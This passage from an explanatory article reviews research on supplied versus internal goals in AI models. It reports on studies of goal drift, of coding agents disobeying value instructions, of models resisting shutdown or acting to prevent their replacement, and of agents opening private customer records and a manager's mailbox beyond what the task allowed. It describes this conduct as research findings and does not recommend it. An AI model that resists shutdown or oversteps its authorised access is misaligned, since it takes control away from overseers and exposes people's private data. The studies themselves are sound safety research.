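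The models that failed to switch kept pursuing profit in the last ten quarters, although the system prompt told them to cut emissions. The experimenters had supplied the profit goal 15 quarters earlier, and the record of the models' trades still reflected it, so the goal counts as internal only if the system boundary includes that record. Someone who saw only the last ten quarters might think the goal was internal anyway. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had missed the edit or had noticed it and continued to pursue profit.

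A model can also resist pressure to abandon a supplied goal but still rank instructions incorrectly, dropping that goal when a user supplies another. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and standard Sonnet usually followed the user, even though standard Sonnet had ignored 30 quarters of emails arguing for the same thing.

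Agents seem to rarely abandon the goal in much longer pieces of work. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tests coding agents that build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. A language model reviewed samples of each agent's work and judged whether they still served the task and whether they followed the agent's initial plan. On large tasks, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled work served the task throughout the run, but only 91.4% of it followed the plan in the last quarter. Nearly all departures from the plan served the goal, usually because someone had approved additional work after the agent wrote the plan.

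Those departures would have counted as drift if measured against the initial plan. The review *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that there is still no general criterion for goal drift, and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation is an open problem. The investment simulation avoids the problem only because each stock clearly serves one goal and not the other.

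### Instructions that conflict with training

If a model tends toward the same behavior even when its instructions are reversed, that is better evidence of an internal goal. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, looked for such a tendency in GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each run consisted of 12 programming tasks with a standing instruction that put one value above another, such as speed above security. They reversed the instruction in some runs, and tested both versions with and without code comments that argued against the instruction.

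With such comments present, GPT-5 mini disobeyed the instruction to put speed first more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. It seldom disobeyed the reverse instruction. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also often disobeyed an instruction to share raw user records when there were comments supporting privacy, but they almost never disobeyed an instruction to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite tendency on privacy.

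The natural explanation is that training gave GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 a preference for security and privacy that no prompt supplied. But the comments are also part of the input, and the two sets may not have been equally forceful. The strongest comments in favour of privacy were written as a mandatory legal notice, effective immediately. A model that obeyed the notice may have been following what looked like a newer instruction from a higher authority, and so only switched from one supplied goal to another. Without any comments, GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to share raw records. A trained preference that needs this much prompting still matters for safety, but the model does not pursue it regardless of its input.

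Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their programs were small, that the instructions forced a somewhat artificial choice between two options, and that they did little to isolate causes. Their experiments also don't test whether a model would act to keep its preferences if someone tried to train them away. Other researchers have reported that models sometimes act to preserve values they acquired in training.

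### Instructions about shutdown

Supplied and internal goals can both give a system a reason to stay on, so when a model resists shutdown, researchers need to test which kind of goal is responsible.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the most comprehensive study so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

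When the researchers then told the models to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in a similar set-up, using a stricter measure that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs when its instructions didn't mention shutdown, in 84% when it was told to allow shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when it was also told that shutdown took priority and how to comply. With that last wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The wording still worked when the researchers told the models that a newer model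 would replace them.

In the most informative variation, the researchers kept the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time. This fits a goal of finishing the problems better than a drive to survive, which would still have given the models a reason to resist.

The simplest explanation of these results is that the models were protecting their work on a task they had received minutes earlier, much as the far-sighted robot locked its card to protect a supplied goal.

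The models could still have a weak drive to survive, which a clear instruction might outweigh. They may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Compliance by a model that suspects a test is hard to interpret for the same reason that the patient robot's obedience was.

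Some evidence points the other way. In a different simulation, by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, most models sometimes acted to prevent their replacement even when the prompt gave them no particular goal and the replacement would have shared their goals. An unfinished task is a less convincing explanation there. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what would benefit the company, and distrust of what the prompt told the models.

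Thorstad argues that Schlatter's results give little reason to expect models to resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The study used one task with no serious harm, most of the resistance that survived an instruction to comply came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions can remove the resistance. These are reasonable limits on what the study can prove, but researchers disagree about how reassuring it is that instructions work. Some think that if a system follows priorities stated in ordinary language, developers can avoid the worst dangers by putting restrictions above the task. Others reply that almost any task gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a system could work this out anew in every session even if no goal carried over between sessions. An instruction about shutdown would then address only one unwanted means to an end, and developers would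 have to anticipate all the others.

### Exceeding the limits of a task

A supplied goal can also lead a system to do things that nobody authorised. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The contact details the agent has are enough, but it also looks through private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

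One test of thirteen models used 648 tasks in which a model could succeed within its limits but had a tempting, unauthorised shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of runs and exceeded its authority in 57%. The models that completed at least 90% of tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of tasks, so it may have stayed within its authority only because it did very little.

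These figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if the shortcut had tempted models in trial runs, and otherwise sent it to people for review. They did show that overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without any violation for 86% of the tasks they analysed. But when people checked 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%.

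Most violations involved collecting too much data. The goal of writing a good email is enough to explain this, since more information might make the email better, so it need not reflect a desire for information or power. In some violations, the agent kept acting or planning after it should have stopped. Sonnet 4.6 did this in about a fifth of the tasks. A supplied goal can therefore last longer than the user intended without becoming a goal that the agent would bring to its next user.

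An agent might also open the mailbox because training had rewarded it for gathering as much context as possible. Kenton and colleagues proposed a test for whether an agent values something in itself, which could distinguish between these explanations. If the agent still opened the mailbox when it knew that nothing there could improve the email, it would have some other reason, which could be a habit or an aim of its own.
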